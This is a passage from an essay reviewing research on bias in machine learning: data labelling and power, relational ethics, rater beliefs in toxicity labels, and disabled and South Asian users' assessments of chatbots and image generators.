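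The survey is now old, and researchers have since measured allocative harm more directly, as Wilson and colleagues did with recruiters. Its recommendation is still reasonable, because a bias measurement means little unless someone specifies whom it is meant to protect.

### Studying power instead of bias

In 2015, Facebook cancelled the accounts of hundreds of Indigenous people in North America because its software did not accept their names as real. The software flagged names with several words or unusual capitalization. *Studying Up Machine Learning Data* (Miceli, Posada and Yang, 2021) accepts that unbalanced training data could explain this and that adding Indigenous names might help. But adding names would leave other questions open, such as who decides what a real name is and whether Facebook needs a real-name policy at all.

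Miceli and colleagues argue that every labelled dataset depends on categories that somebody chose, and that the people who do the labelling seldom choose them. Clients and managers write the instructions, and a platform can ban a worker who does not follow them. Correcting the labels leaves the categories and the people who set them unexamined. Miceli and colleagues therefore want researchers to "study up", a phrase from the anthropologist Laura Nader, by investigating the organisations that order the data.

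They interviewed data workers in Argentina who earned the equivalent of $1.80 an hour, and a retired Venezuelan whose monthly pension was worth $1. People in that position have good reason not to question an instruction. But the article is a commentary and does not test whether low pay or fear of a ban changes the labels. It says that reducing bias in data can sometimes limit harm, but that a more accurate system can still do damage, as when an oppressive government gets better face recognition.

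### Birhane's relational ethics

Birhane claims that people exist through relationships and change with them, and that what a society considers fair changes too. If so, there is no single correct description of society to measure a dataset against, and nobody can remove bias permanently. Birhane also holds that the people a system harms most are best placed to recognise the harm, so ethical work should start with them. It should ask what a tool is for, who benefits and who suffers before asking how to make its dataset representative.

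Relational ethics also puts understanding a pattern before using it to make predictions. The bank in the loan case would have to ask why minority applicants have worse credit histories and whether refusing them loans will make those histories even worse. Birhane deliberately offers no list of fixes.

If no description of society is uniquely correct, it is not obvious why one group's account of injustice should carry more weight. Birhane says that the position is not relativism, and the two claims can both be true. People may reasonably disagree about what share of doctors in a dataset should be women and still agree that a hospital system that misses women's heart attacks harms them.

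### How raters' beliefs affect toxicity labels

Toxicity detectors learn from people's ratings, so the raters' views can end up in the model. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) measured how much those views affect ratings in the United States. In their first study, 641 people rated the same 15 posts: five anti-Black, five in African American English and five that merely contained swear words. The raters also answered questions about their politics and beliefs, including a set measuring denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities, which the team calls racist beliefs.

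Raters with higher scores for racist beliefs rated the anti-Black posts as less racist. The correlation was −0.57, so these scores accounted for about a third of the variation in the ratings. Some of that correlation is almost inevitable, because one of the posts played down anti-Black racism and the questions used to measure racist beliefs covered a similar opinion. The raters' race made less difference. Black raters gave the anti-Black posts an average of 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness, compared with 3.59 from white raters.

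For the posts in African American English, the same belief scores explained less than 1% of the variation in racism ratings. The political pattern was clearer in a second study, in which 173 people rated 571 posts. Conservatives rated posts in the dialect as both more offensive and more racist. Sap and colleagues had expected white raters to judge the dialect more harshly than Black raters, but found no significant difference. This is some evidence against a simple version of standpoint theory, and against the idea that a developer can improve the labels just by hiring more Black raters. However, the first study had only about 80 Black raters and five posts in the dialect, so it could have missed a small effect.

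Sap and colleagues also compared the ratings with scores from Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector. On anti-Black posts, its scores correlated more strongly with the racism ratings of people who scored high for racist beliefs (0.29) than with those of people who scored low (0.17). The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and they call this analysis a pilot.

These results show that workers' opinions affect labels, though Miceli and colleagues object to treating those opinions as the main problem. Developers choose which workers to hire, what to tell them and whether to average their answers. In an earlier experiment that Blodgett and colleagues cite, raters were much less likely to call tweets in African American English offensive after the researchers who ordered the labels told them about possible differences in dialect.

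### What disabled people noticed in a chatbot

For *I wouldn't say offensive but* (2023), Gadiraju, Kane and colleagues held 19 online focus groups with 56 disabled people. Each group gave a chatbot built on Google's LaMDA model three prompts, such as a request for a story about a disabled person doing their job, then asked it further questions. In one story, a man in a wheelchair could not cross a street without a ramp until a little girl carried him across. In another, a man with no legs became a successful comedian and bought two new legs.

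Participants objected that the disabled characters in these stories were helpless, wanted somebody to "fix" them, or existed to inspire everyone else. They rarely called the stories toxic or offensive. When the prompt did not name a disability, the chatbot mentioned wheelchairs most often, although 20 of the participants were blind and many had invisible disabilities.

In a follow-up survey, the team asked whether the chatbot's replies were toxic, hateful or insulting, as earlier projects had, and added questions about stereotypes and misinformation. Participants suggested 33 more descriptions, including "dehumanizing" and "violation of autonomy". The comedian's story has a happy ending, so a test for negative language could easily have passed it.

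Praise can also hide unfair treatment in hiring. *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations* (2026) describes research in which ChatGPT compared CVs that were identical except for a mention of disability. It often praised the disabled candidate too warmly while subtly playing down their experience. In *Common Sense or Ableism?*, Halevy, Wenzel and colleagues (2026) point out that what standard reasoning tests treat as common sense may not apply to disabled people.

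The focus groups cannot show how often the chatbot told such stories in ordinary use, because the team chose prompts about disability. Participants suspected that the stereotypes came from the training data, but the team did not examine it.

### What South Asian users noticed in generated pictures

In *AI's Regimes of Representation*, Qadri, Shelby and colleagues (2023) worked with 36 people who knew Pakistan, India or Bangladesh well. Participants suggested subjects, which the team turned into 120 prompts for four image generators. The participants then discussed the pictures in focus groups with others who knew the same country.

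Some failures were easy to see. The generators could imitate Monet but not the famous Pakistani painter Sadequain, and "a photo of a house of worship" produced churches. Others took local knowledge to spot. A prompt about Bangladesh's Language Day, which honours Bengali, produced Hindi text. Pictures of the Bangladesh Liberation War showed men in turbans who looked to one participant like Indian soldiers. Girrbach and colleagues' race classifier has a single category for South Asian people, so a count based on it could have recorded those soldiers as correct.

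People from the same country also noticed different things. A Dalit academic from India, whose community is at the bottom of the caste hierarchy, saw that pictures of Dalit life showed dirt and hardship but no dances or celebrations. A prompt for a Dalit family celebrating Diwali produced a picture of an upper-caste celebration. Participants from other castes did not identify this pattern.

That is direct but limited evidence for the modest version of standpoint theory. Each participant reviewed four pictures for each of four or five prompts, and the team did not systematically recruit people of different castes or classes. All the participants spoke English and 17 of the 36 were academic researchers, so the study probably missed harms that poorer people would have noticed.

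### Asking a model to speak for a group

To save time and money, a developer may have a language model answer as a member of a group would, instead of consulting real members. Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson argued in 2025 that this misrepresents groups and flattens them, meaning the model's answers vary less than those of real members. For example, if 40 of 100 blind people prefer a less common description of themselves, a model that always gives the most likely answer will never give that one.

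Models do better at judging text. *How Toxicity Classifiers and Large Language Models Respond to Ableism* (2024) had 160 people rate 100 social media comments aimed at disabled people. Language models and toxicity classifiers both rated the comments as less toxic than disabled people did. But the language models' ratings of how ableist (prejudiced against disabled people) the comments were came close to disabled people's own ratings. The models were worse at explaining their ratings, and a later version of the study, *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (2024), found the explanations judgmental and lacking in nuance.

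*Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), a newer study, is more favourable to the models. Disabled participants evaluated annotations of ableist language by GPT-4o and by trained members of the disability community, and agreed with both equally. Models may therefore be useful for finding kinds of harm that people have already described, but this result does not show that they would detect new ones.

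### When equal treatment is the mistake

Substitution tests usually assume that a model should give the same answer whichever group the text mentions. Angelina Wang, Michelle Phan, Daniel Ho and Sanmi Koyejo questioned this in 2025 with tests of what they call difference awareness, the ability to treat groups differently when the context calls for it. For example, the US military draft applies to men and not to women, so a model that gives the same answer for men and women is wrong. Calling a Muslim person a terrorist may do more harm than calling a girl one, because it repeats a common prejudice. Wang and her colleagues found that existing methods for reducing bias can make models worse at recognising such differences. Gemini made a similar mistake when it depicted some German soldiers from 1943 as Black or Asian.

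Some writers on medicine defend unequal performance. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* argues that doctors may use an algorithm that works better for disadvantaged patients than for others, provided it serves health equity and the final decisions are fair. *Not all biases are bad* likewise accepts a bias that increases equity or at least does not reduce it. On this view, a gap in accuracy does not by itself show that a system is unfair. Developers could use this argument to excuse almost any gap, so those who rely on it should have to identify the patients who benefit and provide evidence that they do.

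### Disagreement within groups

The people affected do not always agree. Some of the disabled participants excused the chatbot because they expected little of AI, and disabled people disagree about whether to say "disabled person" or "person with a disability". Some South Asian participants hoped image generators would bring attention to folk art, while others feared that mass production would push its makers into obscurity. *Situated Data, Situated Systems* (2020) adds that the same person can be dominant in one context and marginalised in another.

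The best response to disagreement about what counts as bias is to record it instead of averaging it away. A majority vote among the Indian participants might well have discarded the complaint about Dalit life. Sap and colleagues suggest that toxicity detectors should predict the spread of people's ratings, which would distinguish a post that a few people find threatening from one that everybody finds mildly rude.

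Somebody still has to decide whose view to act on. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* opposes imposing egalitarian accounts of bias, and giving priority to the worst-off is a moral position that not everyone shares. But a developer who simply chooses a metric also imposes a moral position. If developers state that position, as Blodgett and colleagues ask, other people can at least challenge it.

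### From focus groups to measurements

Studies of 36 or 56 people can help researchers decide what to measure, but they cannot show how common a problem is or compare hundreds of models. *ABLEist* (2025) used concepts from disability studies, such as the stereotype of disabled people as inspiring or superhuman, to build eight measures of harm in hiring. It found that models' answers were significantly more harmful towards disabled candidates, in ways that many existing safety tools failed to detect.

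*Who Gets Left Behind?* (Dash, Bangera and colleagues, 2025) tested accessibility advice from 17 models against nine categories of disability. The advice often addressed vision, hearing and mobility, but focused less on speech, mental health and several other categories. The focus groups had noticed something similar about wheelchairs, although the two studies measured different things.

Engineers may also object that they still cannot tell when a system is good enough to release. This objection applies especially to Birhane's approach, which treats the work as never finished. But a data audit does not supply a threshold either. Someone has to choose the target share, and even the four-fifths rule in American hiring is a convention, not a figure derived from data. Gadiraju and colleagues propose questions that raters could answer about each reply, such as whether it violates a person's autonomy.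 A company could set a limit on how many replies fail, then ask disabled people whether the limit is acceptable. The limit would have a clear purpose, though it would still be partly arbitrary.

### Can blaming society excuse developers?

If bias comes from society, a company can say that its system merely reflects society. Miceli and colleagues describe this trap: "If society is biased, then biased AI cannot be avoided." Researchers then keep working on technical fixes that they know can never fully succeed, and nobody asks who owns the system or whether it should exist.

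Their answer is to look for particular decisions and the people who made them. People at Facebook chose to require real names and to enforce the rule with software. Facebook could have stopped cancelling Indigenous people's accounts without first ending prejudice against them. This approach holds developers responsible for more, because it includes choices that a data audit would not examine. It works only when the analysis is this specific, since blaming power in general can leave each person with as little responsibility as blaming society does.
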